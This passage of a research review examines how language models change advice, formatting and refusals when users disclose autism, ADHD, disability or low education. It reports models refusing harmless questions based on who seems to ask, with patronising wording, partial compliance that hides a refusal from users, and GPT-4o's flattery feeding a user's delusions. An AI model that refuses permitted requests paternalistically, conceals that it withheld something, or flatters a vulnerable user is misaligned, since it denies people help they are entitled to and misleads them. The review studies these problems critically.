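The second remedy is to give users a control, such as a slider between comfort and opportunity, which developers could build by adjusting the model's internal activity. A slider accommodates different preferences, but the same person may want caution about a party and encouragement about a date, and would have to keep moving it. Taheri and colleagues found a similar problem with a proposed control over whether an assistant should remember each message. Four of the eight people who discussed it rejected it, and one said they couldn't define in advance when a fact about them would be relevant. A button under each reply that offers a bolder or more cautious version would probably work better, because the user can decide after seeing the advice.

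Wohn and colleagues also suggest showing users the spread of possible replies, much as the charts did in the interviews. One participant recommended asking the same question with and without mentioning autism and comparing the answers, which requires no new technology.

There is some evidence that showing people an AI's bias helps them resist it. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with an AI's help, and those who saw a visual display of its bias decided more fairly. But the display made the system harder to use and didn't significantly reduce people's tendency to defer to the AI. An older experiment, *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), found that ordinary explanations made people better at recognising that a model was unfair, but their own decisions became less equal between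 men and women.

A full chart would also be a lot to take in for someone who only wants to know whether to go for drinks. An assistant could instead generate a second answer in the background with the diagnosis removed, and add a sentence only if its advice differs. That would take more computation, but users would learn about the difference when it affected them.

The last proposal is a set of five conditions for consent, which Wohn and colleagues adapt from a framework for social media by Im and colleagues. Use of a disclosure should be:

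- voluntary, so that the assistant uses only what the user has chosen to tell it;
- informed, so that the user knows how the company will store the information and how it may change the replies;
- revertible, so that the user can withdraw it later without deleting the whole conversation;
- specific, so that it concerns particular traits and why they matter;
- unburdensome, so that none of this takes much effort.

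Wohn and colleagues know of no way for a model to learn that a user is autistic unless the user says so. But one blind participant in a study by Taheri and colleagues thought ChatGPT had worked out their blindness from the material they gave it. Taheri and colleagues also cite an analysis of 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about its users, which found that it had saved 96% of them without being asked. They suggest that assistants show users such inferences and let them confirm, correct or delete them.

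It is even harder for users to know how saying "I am autistic" changes the advice they get. Measuring the effect in six models took hundreds of thousands of replies, which no user could collect. Companies can run such tests and could publish the results for each new model.

The last two conditions conflict, as Wohn and colleagues acknowledge, because specific information takes effort to provide. They suggest that the assistant ask follow-up questions where appropriate. None of Taheri's participants suggested unprompted that an assistant ask about disability, and one was uncomfortable with profiling questions, although another would have answered them. An assistant can avoid this problem by asking about the user's goal instead of their diagnosis, for example, "What are you hoping to get out of the evening?"

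Only one of Taheri's 12 participants reported autism or another form of neurodivergence, so autistic users may want something different. But the physical cases show fairly clearly that giving everyone the same advice isn't a safe default.

### Newer models and other disabilities

The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and several generations of more capable ones have followed. Nobody seems to have repeated the audit on current models, so its percentages may not apply to them.

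*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) is the closest test on somewhat newer models, though it covers carrying out tasks rather than giving advice. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of harmless tasks when given no information about the user, 38.1% when given a short biography, and 46.0% when the biography also mentioned a mental health condition. The biography alone accounted for more than half of the increase, which is another reason to want a neutral self-description in the autism audit.

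*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that information about the user made nine models more emotionally validating when they gave personal advice, but also more willing to challenge how the user had framed the problem. If this extends to autism, newer models might question a user's reluctance to go out more often than older ones did.

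*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) covers 41 models and includes cases of autism and ADHD. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of replies to patients and caregivers, but in 66% of replies to clinicians asking about the same cases. So models vary their caution by who is asking, which is sensible when that person is a clinician. The comparison doesn't show what happens when a user adds a diagnosis to an everyday question.

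Audits of other disabilities mostly test something other than how advice changes when users disclose a disability. In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) gave 21 models pairs of questions, such as how parents can support children's education at home and how they can do so for children with vision impairments. They conclude that mentioning a disability made replies more negative, more stereotyped and less accurate. Their main measure is the share of pairs in which the reply about disability scored at least 5% worse. For tone, that share was 50% to 62%. This isn't very informative without the share that scored better, because chance alone would make many replies score worse. The two questions in a pair also call for different answers, and most of the disability questions are about disabled people rather than from them.

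*ABLEIST* (2025) found far more ableist content in model-written hiring conversations about disabled candidates, including autistic ones, than in those about other candidates. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) tests whether GPT-4o links ADHD with gender, and *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* covers adaptation through system prompts. No published audit seems to test whether saying "I have ADHD" changes the advice a user gets in everyday dilemmas. The result is hard to predict because a model that stereotypes people with ADHD as impulsive could either tell them to slow down or assume they want permission to take a risk.

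## Describing a user's neurodivergence versus giving explicit instructions

When a user mentions only a diagnosis, the model has to infer how to adapt, and in the disclosure audit the models often responded cautiously. Users and companies can instead state what they want in a system prompt. Gupta and Buryi compared the two approaches in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, using a set of tests they call NDBench.

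OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 24 queries with no system prompt, with a profile of the user, and with the profile plus four instructions. The four invented profiles describe a user with ADHD, autism, dyslexia, or both autism and ADHD. Two models, three prompt conditions, four profiles and 24 queries give 576 replies. Some queries are about planning, technical subjects or distress, and others are "masking bait", in which the user asks how to seem more normal.

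The instructions, somewhat shortened, are:

1. Use lists or short labelled sections with headings, avoid dense paragraphs, and match the user's preferred format and level of detail.
2. Break tasks into concrete steps, starting with the easiest.
3. Don't advise the user to mask or seem normal. If they ask how to conform, acknowledge the pressure and offer other strategies.
4. Briefly acknowledge the user's experience, then give practical advice, and don't ask questions if there is enough to go on.

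Besides a diagnosis, the profile lists the user's traits and preferred format, level of detail and tone, so it is already partly a set of instructions. NDBench therefore can't show what effect "I have ADHD" would have on its own.

### What the instructions changed

The table shows the average change from replies without a system prompt.

| | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|
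| Length in tokens (words or parts of words) | +38.8 | +83.8 |
| Headings per reply | +1.57 | +2.24 |
| Words per numbered step | +6.0 | +12.6 |

With full instructions, replies were about 22% longer, but the share of bulleted lines didn't change. Gupta and Buryi conclude that the models restructured their answers and didn't just change their tone. But the instructions asked for headings and concrete steps, so the restructuring mostly shows that the models followed instructions. Counting headings also can't show whether the advice under them differed.

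Hedging words such as "maybe" and "might" fell from about two per reply to fewer than 0.5, whether the profile came alone or with the instructions. This probably suits very literal readers, but some hedges carry information. If a user asks what a colleague meant by a remark, replacing "She might be annoyed" with "She is annoyed" presents a guess as a fact. Emojis rose from almost none to about one per reply, an odd adaptation for autistic readers, since some of them find emojis ambiguous.

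Two language models then scored how strongly each reply encouraged masking, from 0 to 4. With full instructions, Claude's average fell from 0.56 to 0.31 and GPT-5's from 0.78 to 0.50. With only the profile, the averages barely changed (0.58 and 0.76). The averages are low partly because they include queries that gave the models little reason to recommend masking. The drop was largest on queries designed to elicit masking advice.

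So a company that doesn't want its assistant to advise users to mask their neurodivergent traits has to instruct it explicitly. It is less clear that the models failed when given only the user's profile. A user who asks how to act more normal has stated a goal, and a preference for short steps and a friendly tone gives the model no reason to reject it. The scoring counts helping with that goal as a harm, but whether it is harmful is the point in dispute.

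### How far to trust the scores

The judges agreed well about masking. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.835 in the paper's text and 0.808 in its table. For how well replies acknowledged the user's feelings, it was 0.735 or 0.700. The paper also gives GPT-5's masking score under full instructions as both 0.50 and 0.40. These inconsistencies make the paper's figures less trustworthy, but they don't affect the main conclusion, since agreement on both measures passes the 0.67 threshold and the masking score falls whichever figures are correct.

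The judges did not agree reliably about whether replies were infantilising, stereotyping or pathologising, or whether they were refusals. For three of these four measures, agreement was close to 0, which can happen when nearly every reply gets the same score. For infantilising it was −0.70, which suggests that one judge regularly gave higher scores than the other. Gupta and Buryi take the low scores as evidence that language models are not broadly patronising towards neurodivergent people, but we can't tell which judge was right, so this is still uncertain.

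The models also generated each reply only once. Without a system prompt, the profile can't affect the answer, so the 192 baseline replies came from 48 different inputs, each used four times. The significance tests probably make the results look more certain than they are, but the changes in headings and length are large enough that this hardly matters.

### Whether longer, more divided replies help

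No neurodivergent people read the NDBench replies, but other studies suggest what they might have thought. Headings seem likely to help. In *FocusView* (2025), viewers with ADHD wanted video transcripts with structured paragraphs and section headings, and seven wanted short summaries. In a bachelor's thesis, *Prompt Engineering for Hermeneutical Justice in LLMs* (Sankara Subramanian Lakshmi, 2025), seven adults with ADHD rated answers from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One complained of "a big block of text" and found it easier to keep their place when the text was in two paragraphs.

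It is less clear that the extra length helps. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which longer dialogues and more information increased mental effort and made people more inclined to stop using a chatbot. But a user with ADHD quoted by Carik and colleagues found ChatGPT's detailed plan for learning to program easy to follow, partly because it included breaks and review days. NDBench counts extra words the same way whether they are useful, as when they turn "Start the report" into "Open last month's report, save a copy and change the date at the top", or a burden, as when they explain why reports matter.

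The same reader may also want different formats for different tasks. *AI accessibility research* describes interviews with ten people who had difficulties with attention, memory or processing information. Seven preferred restructured replies for step-by-step tasks such as study plans, but nine wanted access to the original reply for writing, research or text they would copy elsewhere. A system prompt that divides every answer into steps would hinder them about as often as it helped. A button to switch between the two versions would serve them better.

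A diagnosis is a poor guide to which layout someone will prefer. *How do adults with neurodevelopmental disorders prefer information being presented?* (Otermans, Seon and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 adults about fonts, spacing, the layout of instructions and other formatting. People with ADHD, autism and learning difficulties such as dyslexia favoured the same options for everything except background colour. Individuals within each group still differ. In *Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD* (2026), an engineer with ADHD who tried a planning tool for two weeks found its task breakdowns useful, but another participant warned that ADHD is "very individual".

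Instructions can also change which causes a model names. Sankara Subramanian Lakshmi used questions such as why many adults with ADHD struggle to stay in work. The plain question and two more elaborate prompts all had a median rating of 4 out of 5 for clarity. But the plain question scored only 2 for recognising outside causes such as inflexible workplaces, while a prompt telling the model to answer as a slow, thoughtful person scored 4. This is weak evidence, with only seven raters, though the difference matters to the user. Someone may have lost a job both because they forgot deadlines and because their manager only mentioned them aloud, but only the second explanation suggests asking the next manager to write them down.

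### Help with appearing less autistic

Suppose an autistic man asks an assistant to help him appear less autistic in a job interview. Under NDBench's third instruction, the assistant should decline and offer other strategies.

In a similar test query, a user whose boss keeps telling them to "read the room" asks how to force themselves to act more normal. Without a system prompt, both models gave practical advice about behaving in meetings. With full instructions, both rejected the goal, and one offered "a translation system" for turning vague social cues into something concrete. That is arguably better advice for this user, who doesn't know what the boss means, but the man with the interview may know exactly what interviewers expect and want to practise it.

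The argument for declining is that masking does harm. The University of Hertfordshire's *Traditional hiring processes & neurodivergent job seekers* notes that research has linked masking to burnout, anxiety and depression. Gupta and Buryi also cite Pearson and Rose, who argue that masking is less a personal choice than a way of coping with stigma. If so, the man's request may reflect pressure more than his own wishes, and an assistant that coaches him adds to that pressure.

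*Understanding Human-AI Misalignment in LLM-Based Job-Seeking Support for Neurodivergent Users* (Hall, Ma and colleagues, 2025) draws on 348 conversations with a career chatbot and interviews with 15 neurodivergent people. The chatbot described applicants with phrases such as "thrives in fast-paced environments", although they tried to avoid such workplaces. An employer who believed this might hire someone into a job that made them miserable.

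The argument for helping is that he is an adult and the choice is his. If he loses the job because an interviewer dislikes his manner, he faces the consequences, not the assistant's developer. Refusing, for his own good, to coach him would meet all three conditions for paternalism. Autistic people also judge for themselves when to adapt. Most participants in *TwIPS* (2024), a study of a texting app, tried to write directly, but three thought directness might not suit disagreements or messages to people they didn't know well. Of the 23 neurodivergent adults whom Giri and colleagues interviewed, 12 described AI as a tool for masking, although some worried about authenticity.

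The argument for helping him mask in a single interview seems stronger, because the evidence of harm is mostly about masking as a way of life. The career chatbot inserted its phrases without being asked, so that study is a good reason not to volunteer masking advice but a weak reason to withhold it from someone who wants it. Stigma does put pressure on him, but so does needing the money, and nobody would refuse to help him prepare for an interview because he needs the money. The argument for helping is weaker if he wants to hide his autism every day for years, because the harm builds up and he may not have noticed. Even then, an assistant should tell him about the harm and let him decide.

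A soft paternalist could use one sentence to make sure he knows that masking is tiring. The assistant might say, "Here are four things interviewers often notice, and how to practise each. Keeping all four up for an hour is tiring, so you may want to choose the ones that matter most to you. I can also help you ask for the questions in advance." This gives him what he asked for and mentions an option that requires no masking.

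It also matters who wrote the instruction. If he put "never help me mask" in his own settings after a bad year, an assistant that reminds him of it is respecting his decision. He can also delete it. If a company wrote it, he may not know it exists. An assistant could leave out advice on eye contact without telling him, and he would go to the interview believing he was fully prepared. A company that keeps such a rule should at least have the assistant say what it is leaving out.

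*ATTUNE* (Muniganti, Doctor and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter rule on a small Google model. The rule forbids advising eye contact as a social strategy, recommending small talk or suggesting that users suppress stimming (repetitive movements that many autistic people find calming). Across 40 replies per condition, terms such as "eye contact" appeared five times with no system prompt, once with a communication profile, and not at all after the researchers added the rule. These counts are small, and they don't distinguish replies that recommend eye contact from replies that advise against it.

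A language model rated the replies' helpfulness at 4.29 out of 5 without the profile, 3.19 with it, and 3.15 with both the profile and the rule. Adding the rule therefore made little difference on average, although most of the ten scenarios had nothing to do with masking. Most of the drop came from adapting to the profile. When a user whose profile called for gentle, undemanding language asked how to handle a job interview, the final version, which the researchers had trained further, replied, "What part of the job interview feels most challenging for you right now?" A question can be a good start, but this reply gave no advice. Muniganti and colleagues argue that generic helpfulness scores favour long answers that could overwhelm some users. They may be right, but no autistic people rated the replies.

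### Training the other side

The interviewer doesn't have to change whether the assistant coaches the man or declines. Haroon and colleagues at Tufts University built *NeuroBridge* to teach neurotypical people instead. The user chats with a direct, literal AI character about a topic of their choice. They type a message, the program offers three versions of it, and they pick the one they think is clearest for an autistic reader.

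If a user asks "Is there a way to speed up a vision model?", the character asks whether the user wants to know if it's possible or wants methods. The program then explains the two readings and suggests "What methods can be used...?" Other exercises cover figures of speech, ambiguous emojis, and blunt remarks that the character doesn't mean rudely. Three autistic students who advised on the design suggested that the character ask which meaning the user intended instead of guessing, because that was closer to how they handle uncertainty themselves.

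The prompts behind the character never mention autism. Haroon and colleagues worried about bringing in the models' stereotypes, so they gave examples of the replies they wanted. As an alternative to NDBench's profiles, any user could likewise show the model two or three good answers without mentioning a diagnosis.

Twelve neurotypical people aged 18 to 34 tried the program in sessions of about ninety minutes. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average of 5.83 to the statement that it helped them recognise differences in communication, and 5.58 to the statement that it would influence how they talk to autistic people. When they met a similar problem later in the session, most picked the clearest message. These results are encouraging but limited, because nobody tested the participants beforehand or watched them talk to an autistic person afterwards.

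The program also reinforced some stereotypes. One participant thought the character's comprehension was "a bit below average" because it took common metaphors literally. Participants still tended to agree (5.33) that social skills training can benefit autistic people, so learning to adapt hadn't persuaded them that autistic people don't need to adapt. Three became defensive about the feedback on blunt remarks, and one of them felt the program was "playing to [the character's] whims". Several others hadn't found the remarks blunt.

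An interviewer who had learned to ask "Which software did you use in your last job?" instead of "Tell me a bit about yourself" would leave the man less to interpret, and perhaps less reason to mask. But NeuroBridge can't do much for him by Thursday. It also depends on interviewers choosing to take part, and those who most need it may be the least interested.

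## Who gets refused, and how the refusal is worded

An assistant that won't coach a man in masking is responding to his request, but a language model can also refuse a harmless question because of who seems to be asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), a study from MIT, showed this with OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Meta's Llama 3.

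### Biographies and exam questions

The researchers gave the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about science and 817 about common misconceptions, with and without a short biography of the user before each question. The biographies differed in the user's education, English proficiency and country. One describes Dr Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston, and another describes Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'". Dr Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai, writes imperfect English, as does Alexei, who is from a Russian village and has had little schooling. The researchers counted it as a refusal if a model chose none of the answers.

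On the misconception questions, all three models did significantly worse for users with little schooling or imperfect English. But these biographies also differ in many other ways, including hobbies, such as Alexei's love of fishing and old cars. The researchers then wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language, so that only the level of education differed. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

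| User | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| American, highly educated | 95.4 | 67.4 | 94.1 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0 | 77.0 | 94.8 |
| American, little schooling | 96.2 | 74.3 | 91.7 |
| Iranian, little schooling | 95.4 | 66.0 | 69.3 |

Only Claude clearly fits the pattern in the paper's title. GPT-4 barely changed, and Llama did much worse with any biography, including the educated American's. But on the misconception questions, Llama did better for the Iranian with little schooling (50.1%) than with no biography (44.1%).

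The refusals also came mainly from Claude. Across all the experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little schooling and between 3.0% and 3.8% from everyone else. Either trait alone made almost no difference. GPT-4 refused at most 0.2% of questions from any group and Llama at most 2%, and both refused most often when there was no biography. Refusals count against accuracy, so they probably explain part of Claude's drop to 69.3%.

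When a villager asked on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude told him that this had nothing to do with his interests, such as fishing and folk music, and was a matter for a doctor. It gave other users the correct answer. Claude gave the topic as its reason for refusing, although the user's biography had made the difference. In another case, Claude said the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village" and that it didn't want to mislead him. This is paternalism, because Claude withheld an answer he had asked for, supposedly for his own good.

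Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated ones. The 43.7% seems to be a share of refusals, although several of their examples are correct answers in mock broken English. Some of the mockery may be role play, since Claude wrote about "my village" and "my schoolin'" as if the user's biography described a character it was supposed to play. That would mean the language came less from contempt, but a real user would still have found it insulting.

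### Later models and disclosures of disability

Nobody seems to have tested the models of 2025 and 2026 with the same biographies, but there are several similar studies. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages and found that open refusals were rare. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions, mostly in Swahili and Zulu, the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. However, the test varied the language, not the description of the user. It also counted a reply as a refusal only if the model openly declined and gave no substantive information, so evasive answers wouldn't have counted.

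Differences in reply quality persist. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 models on writing requests in more and less fluent English, and the least fluent requests got substantially worse replies. The replies reproduced weaknesses in the users' vocabulary and style, but not their spelling mistakes.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested how two models respond when users state their race or nationality. The models had to complete sentences from Wikipedia on subjects such as politics and religion. Google's Gemma 3 refused 7.5 percentage points more often when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white, and 1.8 points less often when he said he was Singaporean. Alibaba's Qwen 3 never refused.

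Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals across the experiment were explicit. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Haq and Saldías attribute the difference between users to safety training, but a request for the full prompt looks more like a failure to handle an unfinished sentence. Either way, one word about himself made the user less likely to get an answer. A user who took the request literally might paste the same prompt again.

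None of these studies mentions disability to the model. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* comes closer by adding "I have a mental health condition" to a user biography. Claude Opus 4.5 and other models refused more harmless tasks when the biography included this sentence. Refusals rose from 27.8% to 32.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 13.1% to 15.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These effects are modest, and not all of the paper's comparisons were significant after correction for multiple tests.

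The paper also tested mentioning a physical disability or a chronic health condition with three of the models, and neither consistently had the same effect. So the models may be reacting to mental health in particular, perhaps because they treat it as a sign of vulnerability. The experiment didn't include autism, ADHD, intellectual disability or dementia, and mentioning one of these may not have the same effect as mentioning either a mental health condition or a physical disability.

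### One question answered five ways

The wording of a refusal also matters to the person who gets it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of responding to the same 20 questions. One was how to recover deleted messages from a phone. Someone might ask this to rescue a relative's messages or to read another person's private conversations.

The replies in the table are invented examples of the five strategies. The numbers are participants' average ratings of each strategy across all the questions, on scales from 1 to 7.

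| Strategy | Example | Helpful | Transparent | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't help with that." | 1.70 | 2.72 | 5.15 |
| Refusal with explanation | "I can't help with that, because reading someone else's messages would invade their privacy." | 2.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | "I can't explain how to recover messages, but I can suggest ways to back up a phone." | 2.59 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
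| Partial compliance | "Phones often keep deleted data for a while. Recovery depends on the model, the settings and how much time has passed." | 3.96 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Full compliance | "Look for a 'recently deleted' folder in the messages app. If they aren't there, restore a backup from before you deleted them." | 5.38 | 5.35 | 2.30 |

The 480 participants, all in the United States, each rated eight replies GPT-4o had written. Before each reply, the researchers gave them a motive to imagine, which was harmless for four questions and malicious for the other four. Some participants got full answers when the motive was harmless and refusals when it was malicious, and the others got the reverse. Everyone saw each of the four kinds of refusal once.

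Partial compliance was clearly the most popular refusal. It scored 1.42 points lower on helpfulness than a full answer, while a direct refusal scored 3.68 points lower. The strategy also had a considerable effect on how ethically appropriate participants found a reply (η² = 0.219, on an effect-size scale from 0 to 1), while the imagined motive had almost none (η² = 0.0004). Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on writing thoughtful refusals rather than detecting bad intentions.

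That conclusion probably goes too far, because the questions were so innocent, such as how vaccines work or the benefits of a balanced diet. Participants would find almost any refusal to answer them absurd, even while pretending to have a bad motive. The results are good evidence about how people react when a chatbot refuses too much, but weaker evidence about how it should handle a dangerous request.

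The strongest predictor of satisfaction was how well the reply matched the participant's expectations (η² = 0.733). This result isn't very informative, since someone who is satisfied with a reply will usually also say it gave the right amount of information.

The transparency ratings are more worrying. Participants found partial compliance about as transparent as a refusal with an explanation, even though partial compliance hides the refusal. They also rated partial compliance only 1.34 points less compliant than a full answer, compared with 4.18 points for a direct refusal. Many may not have noticed that the chatbot was withholding anything.

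Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a design philosophy, although they say it creates "an illusion of compliance". The strategy has some merit, because general information is often better than none and nobody has to feel accused. But a company that chooses it because users won't notice the refusal is deceiving them. The nine models the researchers tested used partial compliance less than other kinds of refusal, and several reward models, which score replies during training, ranked it last. Zheng and colleagues regard this as a problem to fix, but it may be an advantage for users who need to know when they have been refused.

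### A taxonomy of refusals

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, studied how models word their refusals, using ideas from pragmatics, the study of how people use and understand language in context. Their taxonomy has three layers:

1. **Action.** The reply delivers all, part or none of what the user asked for.
2. **Reason.** A reply that delivers none of it may give no reason, or it may cite inability, the developer's rules, or ethics and law.
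3. **Form.** The refusal is explicit or implicit. It may also have any of eleven further features, including an apology, sympathy, criticism of the request and an offer of something else.

The plain reply to the woman who wanted a sick note begins "I won't write this note, because it would be a forgery." It explicitly refuses the whole request, gives an ethical reason, criticises the request and offers help with an honest message instead. "Sick notes normally come from a doctor who has examined you" also provides nothing she asked for, but the refusal is implicit.

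This taxonomy defines partial compliance differently and requires the reply to deliver a recognisable part of the task. The vague reply about deleted messages would probably count as an implicit refusal, because it offers no way to recover them.

When a refusal has several true reasons, choosing which one to give frames what caused it. Li and colleagues point out that giving an ethical reason places responsibility on the user, while citing the rules places it on the company.

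Researchers sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to classify the replies. The models refused in 77% of cases. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none, 6% cited rules and 1% cited inability. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason 92% of the time, whereas GPT-4o gave no reason 92% of the time. Ninety per cent of refusals were explicit, and none contained a hedge such as "I don't think I can do this". OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%.

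GPT-5.5's labels are fairly reliable on whether a refusal was explicit, which matters most here. Its agreement with human coders on this was 0.88 out of a possible 1. Agreement was lower (0.59) on whether a reply suggested a morally better course of action, so the findings about moralising are less certain.

Li and colleagues worry that the models are adopting "a stance of moral superiority", and they want less condemnation and more care for the user's feelings. Their concern is reasonable, but explicit, unhedged refusals help people who take words literally. A model can drop the condemnation and stay explicit. For example, "I won't write this note, because your employer would think your doctor had written it" gives the reason without calling the user a forger.

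Softening a refusal can also make it more insulting. When one user asked how to injure someone with a knife, Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggested seeing a mental health professional if the user had thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues count this as sympathy but note that such replies can imply the user is mentally ill. An autistic person who had worded an innocent question badly might find that especially hurtful.

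The taxonomy counts "I can't help with that" as an explicit refusal, but a literal reader may think the assistant lacks the ability and try again later. "I won't" is more accurate when the assistant could do the task. Most of the requests in this study were plainly harmful, which may have made the models blunter than usual. They could well be vaguer when refusing a less plainly harmful request, such as one for a sick note.

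### Whether to state the refusal

Noticing partial compliance takes more work than understanding a hint. The reader has to compare the reply with her question, see that the useful part is missing, and realise that the omission was deliberate. If she misses this, she may try to act on the incomplete advice, or decide that she asked badly and keep rephrasing the question.

Autistic readers may miss an implied refusal more often on average. The cartoon test by Wilson and Bishop also included ten questions for which the character's answer was more explicit. Autistic adults got 9.2 of these right on average and non-autistic adults 9.6, so the large gap between the groups on implied answers almost disappeared. The difference on explicit answers may be slightly understated, because the researchers excluded people who did unusually badly on those questions. Non-autistic adults also missed about a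 fifth of the implied answers, in some cases by responding "don't know", so explicit wording would probably help some of them too.

Other research is more encouraging about indirect language. *Children with Autism Understand Indirect Speech Acts* (Kissine, Cano-Chervel and colleagues, 2015) tested 15 autistic children aged 7 to 12 with a Mr Potato Head toy. An adult made a statement that was meant as an instruction to put a garment on the toy, and the paper concludes that autistic children can understand such requests from context. But the toy gave the children a lot of context, while someone reading a chatbot's reply has only the text.

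A warning in advance may also help. *Understanding indirect requests for information in high-functioning autism* describes Paul and Cohen's colouring experiment, in which autistic participants did better when the experimenter had told them to expect requests. The comparison group did not show this benefit. An assistant could tell users at the start, "If I leave something out on purpose, I will say so." People interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental-health conversations, also wanted chatbots to explain their limits before refusing anything.

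An assistant can't reliably judge from a user's writing whether they need a refusal stated explicitly. According to *If you catch my drift*, the ability to infer implied meaning is distinct from vocabulary and grammar, so someone who writes fluently may still miss a hint.

Neither Zheng's team nor Li's tested refusals with readers who take language literally or struggle to infer unstated meaning. Zheng's team reported only participants' ages and English proficiency. Four-fifths were native or bilingual English speakers and only one rated their English as low as intermediate, so hardly anyone in the sample was like Alexei. Li's team studied the models' replies without asking any users about them. The argument for stating refusals explicitly to readers who take language literally or struggle to infer rests on research about everyday answers and requests, and it needs a direct test.

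Users might lose very little if chatbots stated their refusals. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether people liked partial compliance because it gave them information or because it didn't say no. To find out, they could have added a sixth strategy that gave the same general information about deleted messages and then said, "I haven't explained how to recover them, because I can't tell whose phone it is." If that sentence lowered ratings by only a few tenths of a point, companies would have little reason to hide the refusal from anyone. If it lowered them by two points, companies would be tempted to leave it out, and readers who can't spot the omission would be worst off.

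Stating exactly what is missing could occasionally tell someone with bad intentions what to search for. In those cases the assistant can say, "I've left some details out because they could be dangerous", without listing them. This is less useful to an honest user, but she at least knows that the answer is incomplete.

It seems better to state refusals openly to everyone and let users who find this too blunt ask for a gentler tone. If a company offered explicit refusals only to users who say they are autistic, those users would have to disclose a diagnosis to get a clear no, and the disclosure might make the advice more cautious or lead to more refusals.

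## ChatGPT's safety routing and the retirement of GPT-4o

Users can find it hard to notice when a chatbot leaves something out or when a model they didn't choose has written the reply. In September 2025, OpenAI began passing some sensitive ChatGPT messages to a more cautious model. Many of the people who objected preferred GPT-4o, a model from May 2024 known for warm and flattering replies. Some of them were autistic or had ADHD and described GPT-4o as an accessibility aid. But Jacob Irwin, an autistic man, was also using GPT-4o when he came to believe he had discovered how to travel faster than light.

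### From the router to the retirement

A router is a program that decides which model answers a message. OpenAI introduced one in August 2025 to choose between a quick model and a slower "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering. That month it also briefly withdrew GPT-4o.

On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would soon also send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI said that people were turning to ChatGPT in their most difficult moments, and that in its tests reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to trick. It expected the new replies to be more helpful as well as safer.

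Users who read the company's blog therefore had some warning. The post gave one example of a sensitive conversation, one where the system detects signs of acute distress. It didn't say what else would count, whether ChatGPT would label the switched replies, or whether an adult could turn switching off.

In October, OpenAI also updated the model itself with advice from more than 170 mental-health experts. The company said this had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80% (Steakin, 2025, *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*). That figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT treated an ordinary message as a crisis, which was the main complaint about the router.

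OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. In an announcement on 29 January, it said users' feedback had shaped its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. ChatGPT users can no longer choose GPT-4o, so safety routing no longer switches them from it to another model. Lawsuits over the model's effects on users continue.

### Jacob Irwin

Irwin was a 30-year-old cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin with no history of psychiatric illness. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) gives his account, which no court has yet tested. He had used ChatGPT since 2023, mostly for work, and sent it 10 to 20 messages a day. In April 2025, a few months after a painful breakup, he began discussing quantum physics with it. By 18 May he was telling his mother about "ChronoDrive", his theory of faster-than-light travel.

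He sent 467 messages over the next two days and hardly slept. On 21 and 22 May he sent 1,460. ChatGPT told him his paper "holds up shockingly well". When he asked how new the theory was, it replied, "You're not 'just' a historical figure. You're what historical figures will study." After a talk with his mother calmed him, ChatGPT told him she had looked at him as if he were still twelve.

His mother took him to an emergency department on 26 May. He signed himself out within a day, against medical advice, and on the way home his family had to stop him jumping from the moving car. He was readmitted involuntarily two days later and had two more stays that summer. His lawyers put the total at 63 days, although the stays they give dates for add up to fewer than 60. In June a psychiatrist diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder, "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions".

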